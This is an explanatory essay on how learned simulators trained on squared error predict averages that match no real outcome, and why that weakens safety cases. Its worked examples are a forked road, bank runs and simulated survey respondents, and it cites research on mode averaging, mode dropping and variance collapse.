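# Mean predictions that match no real outcome in safety cases built on learned simulators

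## Safety cases and learned simulators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers have begun to write them too. Some of the evidence now comes from learned simulators, which are models trained on data to simulate how people, markets, drivers or other machines respond to an action. These simulators can make an error that ordinary accuracy scores can hide. When a cause the simulator does not observe divides outcomes into separate groups, the average prediction can fall between the groups and describe an event that never happens. Testing may then miss the outcomes that do happen.

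### Claim, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. The paper's definition ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a car on dry motorways therefore does not support the claim that the same car is safe on icy lanes.

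Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, a dataset or the output of a simulation. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

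Suppose a company wants to run an automated car on a road that forks. It claims that the car will not hit the vehicle ahead as the two approach the fork. As evidence, it offers a log of 10,000 simulated approaches without a collision. It argues that the simulated vehicles behave as real ones do, so a car that avoids them will avoid real ones. Nothing in the log supports this argument. Even if the log is complete and correct, the claim can still be false if the simulated traffic did things that real traffic does not.

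### Learned and engineered simulators

An engineered simulator computes what happens next from equations and rules that somebody wrote down: masses, friction, tyre grip, the timing of a traffic light. A learned simulator gets the same step from recordings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the common form for driving:

$$p_{\theta}(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\leq t}, a_{\leq t}, c)$$

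The model takes all observations so far (*o*), the actions so far (*a*) and optional settings (*c*), and outputs a probability for each possible next observation. A program samples one observation, adds it to the history and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces a rollout, or one simulated history. Some learned simulators return a single best guess instead of probabilities, and these are the most exposed to the error described above.

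Errors are harder to locate in a learned simulator than in an engineered one. In an engineered simulator, they usually trace back to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting. In a learned one, according to *Physical AI* (2026), they are spread across the weights, the fitted numbers inside the network. An engineer who finds the tyres too grippy in a physics engine can change the friction value, but a network has no such value to change. Training data can also bias the simulator. Demonstrations of a task rarely include failures, so a model that learns from them tends to predict that actions succeed, which is a problem when the simulator is used to find failures.

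In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) describe the move to generative simulators as an inversion of trust. Classical testing uses a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted driving system, but a generative simulator is itself unverified. The researchers call its distance from reality "immeasurable" because it produces futures for which no recording exists. That seems too strong, since developers can still compare how often something happens in simulation with how often it happens in reality. The highest level of evidence that Oefinger and colleagues propose is a measured correlation of this kind.

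It is not obvious what to measure in a learned simulator, because its prediction error may not reveal how a controller will behave in it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One of them, trained from scratch on 6 million physics transitions, predicted unseen physics data better than an already released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet an existing walking controller fell in 39% of the episodes generated by the new simulator and in none of those generated by the released model. The new simulator had been through only about a fifth of its training data, so longer training might close this gap.

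### Why developers use them

Real trials are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* cites customer experiments that take months, hard-to-reach groups, and ethical limits on what researchers may ask patients. In robotics, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes learned simulators as a replacement for costly physical trial and error.

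A safety case also needs to cover rare events, such as a tornado or a truck facing the wrong way. A fleet of cars can drive for years without meeting either, so driving recordings contain few examples. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, addresses this by building its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator can then produce plausible tornadoes, but footage alone does little to show whether drivers near a simulated tornado behave like drivers near a real one.

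Current uses cover all four of the subjects that matter here:

- People: CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health company, tries out messages and services on "agentic twins", AI agents grounded in responses from more than 400,000 participants.
- Markets: *M3* (2026) presents a model that generates many possible sequences of buy and sell orders, which analysts can use to test whether a market would still function under stress.
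- Drivers: Waymo rehearses its driving software in generated camera and lidar scenes, including replays of real drives in which the car takes a different route.
- AI models: as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains, the company replays past conversations with a candidate model, and for coding agents a second language model stands in for the tools.

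A simulator can be suitable for one use but not another. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup has built agents from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. Gallup might use the agents to pre-test survey questions but will not use them for its published population estimates. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

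### The car at the fork

In the earlier example of the forked road, a concrete divider separates the two branches. Half the drivers bear left and half bear right, depending on where they live. The simulator receives camera images, which don't show a driver's home address. The driver's destination is therefore a hidden cause, meaning that it changes the outcome but the simulator doesn't observe it.

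A distribution over the outcomes gives each possible path its probability, here one half for the left branch and one half for the right. Each of its two peaks, with the similar paths around it, is a mode, and a distribution with two or more separated modes is multimodal. (Elsewhere in AI, the word often means a system that handles both text and images.) A point prediction gives one path and no probabilities. Training very commonly minimises squared error, which pushes the predicted path towards the average of the paths in the data. If those paths turn 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right equally often, their average is straight ahead, into the divider.

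This is a serious problem for the company's safety case. In the simulation, the vehicle in front always drives at the concrete. Real vehicles either drift left across the automated car's path or brake late and swing right, and the simulation never tests the car's response to either.

Whether a cause is hidden depends on what the simulator observes. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the everyday example of a lane whose arrows allow both going straight and turning left. Both paths are plausible until the driver switches on an indicator or starts to edge left, after which one mode is enough. Markets have no equivalent signal, and *TradeFM* (2026) notes of its share-trading data that any single participant sees only part of the market's true state.

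Averaged paths also occur in practice. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) examined a network that could output only one path per vehicle. At an intersection, the network predicted roughly the average of going straight and turning right. This would barely affect an overall error score, because about 95% of the vehicles in the test data were going more or less straight.

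The error is avoidable. *FlowATC* (2026) used a method that samples many possible futures to predict the paths of aircraft at 28 points where routes branch. The method predicted that 32.2% of flights would continue straight, and 32.9% did.

### Three faults that look alike

Mode averaging is easy to confuse with two other faults, variance collapse and mode dropping. In a hypothetical group of 100 cars at the fork, 50 bear left and 50 bear right, each by about 20 degrees. A few on each side cut the corner or swing wide.

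Mode averaging means predicting a blend of several modes, which may be impossible or very unlikely. Mode dropping means never producing outcomes from one of the real modes. Variance collapse means producing outcomes that vary less than real ones.

| Fault | The 100 simulated cars | Average heading | Could each path happen? | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode averaging | All go straight on | Correct | No | Both turns |
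| Mode dropping | All bear left | Wrong | Yes | Every right turn |
| Variance collapse | 50 left and 50 right, each group on one tidy line | Correct | Yes | Corner-cutting and wide swings |

In this example, comparing the simulated average with the real one detects only mode dropping, and asking an expert whether individual paths look real detects only mode averaging, so neither check detects variance collapse.

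The fault is also common. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared real people's survey answers with language models' predictions of those answers. For the typical question, the spread of the predictions was 0.49 to 0.99 times that of the human answers, depending on the dataset, and below two thirds in three of the four datasets. A low ratio does not by itself show what is wrong, because it could come from a model that gives everybody the average answer or from one that leaves out a whole camp of opinion.

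Counting the correct outputs, or modes, that a network captures distinguishes networks that average the modes from those that drop some. Li, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *EBGAN-MDN*, tested several networks on a toy problem in which every input had two correct outputs. A network trained on squared error captured an average of 0.03 modes, practically neither. A network trained adversarially, against a second network that scores its outputs, captured 0.99, producing one correct output and missing the other. A mixture density network, a 1990s design that outputs several weighted peaks, captured 1.99.

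Fixing averaging can cause dropping, where the model leaves out some possible outcomes. When the developers of the 2018 vehicle predictor allowed it two paths instead of one, it predicted the straight path and the right turn separately but missed the left turn, which appeared only when they allowed three. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), a paper on adversarially trained generators, attributes dropping to the training objective. Some objectives penalise an implausible output heavily and a missing one only mildly, so the model does best by keeping to outputs that are likely to be plausible, even if it leaves others out.

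Designers sometimes want a learner to drop one of the behaviors it was shown. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that blends the two paths hits the obstacle, and the paper's remedy is to learn only one side, since one way round is enough. This is sound for a machine that does the driving, but not for a simulator of other drivers, who will keep choosing both sides whatever the simulator has learned.

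### A warning from the 1990s

Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) stated the problem for neural networks in general. A network trained on squared error approximates the average of the correct answers for each input, and the average of several correct answers may not be correct.

Bishop's main example was a robot arm with two links. The arm can often reach a given spot with its elbow either up or down. Averaging the joint angles of the two poses gives a straight arm, which overshoots the target. Bishop trained a standard network on 1,000 random poses, and its errors were largest where both poses were possible. For an arm one unit long, its root-mean-square positioning error was 0.0578, compared with 0.0053 for his mixture density network. Another experiment ruled out the data as the cause. A standard network fitted 1,000 points very well when each input had one answer, but fitted the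 same points badly when he swapped inputs and outputs, so that some inputs had three answers.

Savage (2000) gave the wider public a related warning in a newspaper column, *The Flaw of Averages*. He described a statistician who drowned while fording a river that was, on average, three feet deep. He also calculated that a retirement fund of $200,000, at a steady return of 14% a year, supports withdrawals of $32,000 a year for 20 years. With the actual American stock returns from 1973 onwards, which also averaged 14%, the money ran out in eight years. His later book of the same name states the general rule that plans based on average assumptions "are wrong on average".

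Savage's flaw and Bishop's are slightly different. A 14% return is possible, but it is a mistake to assume it every year. Bishop's straight arm is itself a wrong answer. The example of the car at the fork has both problems, since nobody drives the average path and the test result depends on which side the real driver takes.

Savage proposed replacing the single average with a simulation that runs thousands of scenarios, each appearing about as often as it would in reality. In the simulations he had in mind, an analyst supplied the range of inputs. A learned simulator has to get that range from data, and if it is trained to predict the average, all of its runs can produce that same average.

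## How a hidden cause puts the mean where no outcome falls

A bank keeps part of its deposits in cash to pay customers who withdraw. In a run, customers rush to withdraw because they fear that others will. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm and one has a run, and that the bank loses about 4% of its deposits in a calm year and about 60% in a run. Within each group, losses are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in calm years and 5 points in runs. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to check.

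The bank uses a learned simulator to predict next year's loss from interest rates, the bank's size and past withdrawals. The hidden cause is a rumour among the depositors, which the simulator does not observe. If the simulator is trained to minimise squared error, it predicts a loss of 9.6%. Losses within 2 percentage points of that figure occur about once in 7,000 years.

### Why squared error gives the mean

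Let *x* stand for what the simulator observes, *y* for the outcome and *a* for the prediction. For a given *x*, training looks for the *a* with the smallest expected squared error. Let μ(*x*) be the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with that *x*. Adding and subtracting μ(*x*) inside the bracket splits the error in two:

$$E[(y-a)^2 \mid x] = E[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x] + (\mu(x)-a)^2$$

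Multiplying out the bracket also produces a cross term, 2(μ(*x*) − *a*) times the average of *y* − μ(*x*). That average is zero by the definition of a mean, so the cross term disappears. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcomes, which does not depend on *a*. The second term is a square, which reaches its minimum of zero only when *a* equals μ(*x*), so the best prediction is the conditional mean.

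Bishop used the same split to derive the result for neural networks. The result holds exactly for a very flexible network with unlimited data, and real networks approach it. The derivation does not require the outcomes to form a single group.

The hidden cause, *z*, enters when the conditional mean is written as a weighted sum:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, E[y \mid x, z]$$

The overall mean is the average of the group means, each weighted by the probability of that group given the simulator's inputs. For the bank, this is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6.

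The weights change when the simulator observes a clue. If news of a rumour raised the probability of a run to one half, the prediction would be 32%, far from both groups. At a probability of 95%, the prediction would be 57.2%, a loss well within the range of real runs. The weights change in the same way at the forked road when a driver switches on an indicator.

More data of the same kind does not help. Huang (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, built an artificial problem in which five rules each gave their own answer to every input. A network trained with squared error, on data that did not record which rule produced each answer, predicted the average of the five. The squared distance from its prediction to the nearest correct answer was 1.30 with 400 training examples and 1.34 with 2,500. When Huang labelled each training example with its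 rule, the error of a network of the same size fell from 0.21 to 0.08 over the same increase in data.

The mean prediction can be physically useless. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot a square object it could grasp in either of two orientations, 90 degrees apart. A planner that minimised squared error chose the diagonal between them, and its grasp was invalid every time. A planner that chose the likelier orientation produced an invalid grasp only 3% of the time, but it never proposed both orientations.

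### Why absolute error gives the median

Absolute error counts the size of a miss without squaring it. Suppose the bank raises its prediction by a tiny amount. The miss grows by that amount in every year whose loss is below the prediction, and shrinks by the same amount in every year whose loss is above it. The change is worthwhile as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above. In symbols, the slope of the expected error is

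$$\frac{d}{da}\,E|y-a| = P(y<a) - P(y>a)$$

The slope is zero when half of the outcomes lie on each side, which is the definition of the median.

The bank's median loss is 4.14%, which is realistic for a calm year, and the actual loss is within 2 points of it about 86% of the time. But the median barely reflects the risk of a run. It would stay close to 4.14% if runs took 90% of deposits instead of 60%, because it depends on how many outcomes lie above it, not on how far above they are. Replacing squared error with absolute error therefore produces a prediction that can actually occur, but it leaves out the run.

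When the groups are equally likely, minimising absolute error may still produce the impossible prediction. At the fork, every heading between the left and right turns has the same expected absolute error, 20 degrees, so a simulator that minimises it could predict a heading straight at the divider.

Users cannot tell what a forecast means unless they know which error measure it was chosen to minimize. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrates this with 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knew how the values arose forecast the true conditional mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). Large values were rare, so the median was less than half the mean and the pessimist's constant guess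 was often closer.

Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters in advance either which score will apply or which quantity to report. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of violence, where a few outcomes are far larger than the rest. A forecaster who expected to be scored on absolute error would have reported the median, so it makes no sense to score a reported mean on absolute error. A safety case that relies on a simulator's point predictions should likewise state which error the simulator was built to minimise.

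### How far apart the groups must be

A hidden cause does not always put the mean in an empty gap. The combined heights of men and women form a single peak, although height is the standard classroom example of a distribution with two. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) used survey data on Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. Those averages are too close together, relative to the standard deviations, to produce two peaks. A simulator that did not observe a person's sex would predict about 66.7 inches, which is a common height.

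For two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation σ, the combined distribution has two peaks only if the group means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling and colleagues prove this from the shape of the normal curve, which bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. The overall mean lies halfway between the group means. If the group means are more than 2σ apart, the overall mean is more than σ from each, so both curves and their sum bend upwards there. By symmetry the sum is also level there, so the overall mean is at the bottom of a valley. If the group means are less than 2σ apart, both curves bend downwards at the overall mean, and the sum has a peak there.

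Groups of unequal size usually have to be further apart. If two groups have the same spread but one holds 30% of the cases and the other 70%, the gap must exceed 2.72σ.

Two peaks do not yet make the mean an unlikely outcome. In *FlowTime*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived how likely it is for two equal groups whose means are a distance Δ apart. They were predicting how long people watch short videos, where some users either skip a video at once or watch it to the end. The probability density at the mean, which is the height of the curve there, is

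$$p(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

Because the distance is squared inside the exponential, the density falls slowly at first and then very fast.

| Distance between group means | Density at the overall mean, as a share of density at either group's centre |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 107% (one peak) |
| 3σ | 64% |
| 4σ | 27% |
| 6σ | 2.2% |
| 8σ | 0.07% |

At 3σ a mean prediction is still an ordinary outcome. At 6σ it is a rarity, and at 8σ it is practically impossible.

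The bank's two groups differ in size and spread, so this formula does not apply to them directly. The mean of 9.6% is 5.6 standard deviations above the centre of the calm group and about 10 standard deviations below the centre of the run group. Almost all losses between 7.6% and 11.6% come from calm years in which the loss is at least 3.6 standard deviations above that group's centre. These are about 0.016% of calm years, or 0.014% of all years, which is about one year in 7,000.

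However, a realistic mean does not prove safety. If runs came once in 100 years instead of once in ten, the mean loss would be 4.56%. That figure would look normal, since the bank loses about that much in many calm years, but a bank that planned for it would still be unprepared for a run. An expert who checks whether predictions look realistic is therefore most likely to miss the rarest disasters.

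### Why adding a margin of error does not solve the problem

Suppose the bank is considering a cash buffer of 20% of deposits, and it fails if withdrawals exceed the buffer. Predicted withdrawals are 9.6% of deposits, less than half the buffer, so the plan passes. But the bank fails whenever there is a bank run, which happens 10% of the time.

An analyst might try to improve on this by adding a measure of uncertainty to the mean. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into the variance inside the groups and the variance between them:

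$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid z)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[y \mid z])$$

The variance within the groups is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 5² = 3.4. The variance between them is 0.9 × (4 − 9.6)² + 0.1 × (60 − 9.6)² = 282.24. The total is 285.64, so the standard deviation is 16.9 points. The hidden cause accounts for almost 99% of the variance.

A network trained by squared error supplies both the mean and the variance, since its remaining error estimates the variance. Bishop pointed out that least squares cannot distinguish a normal distribution from any other with the same mean and variance, so the natural step of putting these numbers into a normal curve can give the wrong shape. The bank's normal curve, centred on 9.6% with a standard deviation of 16.9, is wrong nearly everywhere.

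| Cash buffer | Verdict from the mean alone | Chance of failure, normal curve | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Fails | 54% | 10% |
| 20% | Passes | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | Passes | 0.8% | 9.8% |
| 70% | Passes | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The normal curve overstates the risk of failure with a 20% buffer and understates it about twelvefold with a 50% buffer. It is therefore a bad guide to where to spend money. Under the normal curve, raising the buffer from 20% to 50% makes failure more than 30 times less likely. In reality, the larger buffer saves the bank in only about one run in 44, because nearly all runs take more than half of the deposits. A safety case claiming a failure rate below 1% for the 50% buffer would be wrong even though its mean and variance were correct.

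The curve also gives a 28% chance that the loss is below zero, meaning that deposits grow. In the example, deposits grow about once in 35,000 years. Such an absurd result is a useful sign that the curve has the wrong shape, but it appears only because zero happens to be a meaningful limit.

### Harm at the mean and mean harm

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of the mean outcome does not determine the mean harm. Let *h*(*y*) be the harm that follows from outcome *y*. Safety depends on E[*h*(*y*)], the average harm across outcomes, which can differ from *h*(E[*y*]), the harm that the average outcome would cause.

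The harm here is the shortfall, meaning the withdrawals that the bank cannot pay. With a 20% buffer, the mean loss of 9.6% of deposits would leave no shortfall. But a run leaves an average shortfall of 40% of deposits, and runs happen one year in ten, so the mean shortfall is 4% of deposits a year, or $4 million for a bank with $100 million in deposits.

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, gives the direction of the gap. It applies to convex functions, which curve upwards or consist of straight pieces that get steeper, as the shortfall does. Draw a straight line that touches *h* at the mean outcome μ and lies on or below it everywhere else. If the line has slope *s*, then

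$$h(y) \geq h(\mu) + s\,(y-\mu)$$

Averaging both sides over all outcomes eliminates the last term, because *y* − μ averages to zero, and leaves E[*h*(*y*)] ≥ *h*(μ). So when harm is convex, testing at the mean either understates the average harm or matches it.

Savage's flaw of averages is the same principle as the inequality. In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, Savage (2026) says that most of the mathematicians and statisticians he asks have heard of the inequality but cannot tell him what it means. In an example from 2002, he described a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic each month because average demand is 5,000. In a month of exactly average demand, nothing spoils and no customer goes without. When demand is lower, stock spoils, and when demand is higher, the company runs out. The average cost is therefore higher than the cost of a month with average demand.

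Many harms in a safety case jump at a threshold, so they are not convex. A car either hits the barrier or misses it, and a bank either fails or survives. For such harms, a test at the mean can err in either direction. A buffer of 8% fails at the mean loss of 9.6%, yet it holds in nine years out of ten. The 20% buffer passes at the mean, although its true failure rate is almost the same. The test is too strict on the first buffer and too lenient on the second.

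### When the mean is the right quantity

The mean is still a useful statistic when harm is linear, meaning that each additional point of loss does the same damage. The harm at the mean then equals the mean harm. Suppose the bank earns 2 cents a year on each dollar deposited and cares only about that income. On $100 million of deposits, a calm year's withdrawals cost it $80,000 and a run's cost it $1.2 million. The weighted average is $192,000, which is 2% of the mean withdrawal of $9.6 million. The bank needs only the 9.6% prediction to estimate its average lost income, even though it will almost never see a loss of that size.

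Squared error can also give the right answer to a question about a threshold if the simulator learns to predict the harm itself. A bank can mark each past year 1 if withdrawals exceeded 20% of deposits and 0 if they did not. The average mark is 0.1, which is the probability of failure. No year has a mark of 0.1 either, but this is not a problem because the figure is read as a probability. Bishop made the general point about classification, where the conditional averages are the class probabilities and can support good decisions. However, the answer covers only a 20% buffer, so a bank that wanted to consider 50% would have to mark the years again.

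A third use of the mean is estimating totals over many cases. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks like this one, all the same size, in countries so separate that a run in one has no bearing on the others. In a typical year, about 100 of them suffer runs. The average loss across all 1,000 is close to 9.6%, with a standard deviation of only 0.53 percentage points, even though that figure almost never describes a single bank. For the average to pass 20%, about 286 banks would have to suffer runs in the same year.

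Economists have defended the mean for a different reason. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that when the public bears the risk of a public investment, the cost of that risk can become insignificant. They concluded that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). Their argument applies even to a single investment if enough people share it, so the government doesn't need to hold many investments whose results cancel out.

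A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. If 1,000 people share a gamble equally, each has a thousandth of the stake. For small stakes, the cost of bearing risk grows roughly with the square of the stake, so each person bears about a millionth of the cost that one person would bear alone, and all 1,000 together bear about a thousandth. The total result is as uncertain as before, but the harm to each person is now almost linear in the size of the loss, so the mean is enough to evaluate the gamble.

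*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) accepts the theorem's mathematics but concludes that it applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. The theorem requires a project's returns to be independent of people's other income. Infrastructure and basic industries often do badly when the whole economy does, so their losses arrive when people can least afford them. Taxes also link a project to people's incomes. The theorem further requires each person's share to shrink as the population grows. This condition fails for public goods, which each person enjoys in full, for an electricity grid that has to grow with the population, and for costs that fall on a small group.

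Their objection about small groups matters a great deal for physical safety, because the injuries from a car crash stay with the people in it and can't be divided among millions of taxpayers the way a government can divide a financial loss.

### Why a shared hidden cause does not average out

The insurer's 1,000 banks were safe as a group because each had its own hidden cause. Now suppose they all operate in one country and a single rumour reaches every bank's depositors. Each bank still has a 10% chance of a run, a mean loss of 9.6% and a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Any one bank's record would look the same as before.

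The split of the variance shows what changes. For the average loss of *n* banks, independent causes divide the whole variance by *n*. A shared cause divides only the part inside the groups:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y})_{\text{independent}} = \frac{3.4 + 282.24}{n} \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar{y})_{\text{shared}} = \frac{3.4}{n} + 282.24$$

| Number of banks | Standard deviation of average loss, independent causes | Standard deviation of average loss, shared cause |
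|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 points | 16.9 points |
| 10 | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 16.8 |

Covering 1,000 banks instead of one reduces the insurer's uncertainty by a tenth of a point. The average loss is about 4% in nine years out of ten and about 60% in the tenth, so a common fund that can cover a 20% loss still fails one year in ten.

Even partial dependence between banks removes much of the benefit of insuring many of them. If the correlation between any two banks' losses were only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss could never fall below 5.3 points, however many banks the insurer added. Ten independent banks would already reach that level.

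A simulator that represents both outcomes can still be badly wrong about the whole system. Suppose it gives each bank a run with probability 0.1 but makes a separate random draw for every bank. Its results for any single bank are correct, but it almost never produces the year in which all the banks suffer runs together. To do so at the right rate, it has to draw the rumour once in each rollout and apply it to every bank. The same holds for a fleet of cars meeting the same ice, or thousands of copies of one AI model receiving the same misleading instruction.

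Bank regulation makes this distinction for loans. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) starts from a portfolio of many small loans, where risks peculiar to one borrower tend to cancel out but risks that affect many borrowers remain. Banks are expected to cover the mean loss through pricing and provisions, as an ordinary cost of business, and they hold capital against losses above the mean.

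The committee's formula still uses a mean, but one conditional on a bad value of the shared cause. It represents all shared risks by a single factor and sets that factor at a level that conditions should exceed in severity only once in 1,000 years. The probability of default then becomes

$$N\!\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

Here *PD* is the average probability of default, *R* measures how strongly borrowers depend on the shared factor, *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. If *PD* is 1% and *R* is 0.2, the conditional default rate is 14.6%. The committee also asks for loss estimates that reflect a downturn if losses on defaulted loans are likely to be higher in one, because long-run averages can understate those losses.

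The same approach applied to deposits would replace the overall mean of 9.6% with the mean in a run, 60%. This is nearly enough for the insurer's 1,000 banks, because the differences between banks cancel out. Their average loss in a run stays within about half a percentage point of 60%, so a fund of 61% would cover it. A single bank's loss isn't averaged with others, so with a 60% buffer the bank would still fail in half of all runs, or 5% of the time.

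## Simulated survey respondents and users

Suppose a pharmacy wants to test a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. Some medicines are dangerous in combination, so the safety of its answers depends on what customers tell it. Half of the customers list everything they take. The other half name only the medicine they are asking about, because they don't think of their herbal sleeping pill as a medicine. Recruiting thousands of customers for the test would be slow, so the pharmacy has a language model play them.

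A simulator that blended the two groups might have every customer write that they take "a few other things". The assistant would ask what those things were and pass the test. But real customers never write this, and the test would leave out the half who mention nothing. This would be mode averaging in words instead of numbers. In studies of simulated people, however, the usual fault is variance collapse, in which the simulated answers vary too little.

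### How a language model stands in for a person

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual prompt as a persona (a description of the person or group to simulate), followed by a situation to react to and then the questionnaire. The model gives each possible next word a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Schröder and colleagues compare this to rolling a die on which more likely words appear on more sides. Raising the temperature setting makes the choices more varied. To simulate a user in conversation, researchers replace the questionnaire with a goal, and the model writes a new message after each reply.

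Researchers can also get a range of answers by reading off the probability that the model gives each answer option, or by asking the model to state the percentages itself, two methods named in *Speak vs. Know* (2026). Another option is to fine-tune a model by training it further on real people's answers. Centaur, for example, is a Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to output a whole group's distribution of answers.

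Training on the next word rewards a model for giving each continuation its true probability, not for predicting a mean. If a persona leaves out the cause that divides people, an ideal model would give each side its share, and repeated sampling would produce both. But real models can heavily favor one answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected short answers from 105 language models. When the models had to name a vegetable, 92% of the answers were "carrot", and only 4 out of 828 were "potato". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses.

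One likely cause is preference training, a later stage of training in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. *SimBench* (2025), a comparison of 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour, found a trade-off between preference training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also blames preference training. On half of the survey questions tested, the models generated claims that agreed with the question whatever the demographic profile, which is mode dropping when real people disagree on the question.

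*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows how little repeated draws for the same persona can vary. Thirty people rated a statement about disliking change. Eight answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4. One language model, sampled 20 times for each persona, answered 2 in 552 of 560 draws. Its average was close to the human mean of 2.07, although 17 of the 30 people had given a different answer. Across all 31 models, repeated draws for the same persona had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.83 among the people.

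The variance split used for the bank applies here too, with personas as the groups. If the variance within personas is almost zero, simulated people can differ only in ways their personas describe, so a cause the personas omit, such as not counting a herbal pill as a medicine, has no effect on the spread of answers.

### Item means, distributions and individuals

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels at which simulated answers can match real ones. Item-mean fidelity means the average simulated answer to each question equals the average human answer. Distributional fidelity means the answers also have the right spread and shape. Individual fidelity means each simulated person departs from the average in the same way as the real person behind the persona. Shuffling the simulated answers among the personas would preserve the means and distributions but destroy the match with individuals.

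The pharmacy needs distributional fidelity, meaning that it has to know how many customers leave out a medicine, but not which ones. Most research does not test for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour simulated respondents and found that 35 tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 tested individuals.

For their own study, Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets. Twin-2K-500 contains 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions about themselves. In the Megastudy, people from the same pool took part in 19 new studies. SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American political survey. For each dataset, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human average for each question from both the human and the simulated answers. The squared correlation between the two sets of differences is the share of people's deviations from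 the average that the language model explained.

| Dataset | Spread of simulated answers (human = 1) | Share of deviations explained | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of giving everyone the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their definitions differ between datasets, so they are comparable only within a row. In every row, giving all participants the same average answer beat a language model that had a description of each participant. The comparison favors the average a little, because the average comes from people who have already answered the question, and researchers often use a simulator because they don't have those answers. But it shows that a respectable accuracy score is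 not evidence that a model can tell people apart.

Some of the unexplained deviation could be noise, since people don't always answer consistently. Twin-2K-500 can separate this out because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

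The person signal is a general tendency to answer high or low. The person-by-item signal is a stable reaction to one particular question, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. The person signal accounted for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, the person-by-item signal for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, which means that much of what the model missed was predictable.

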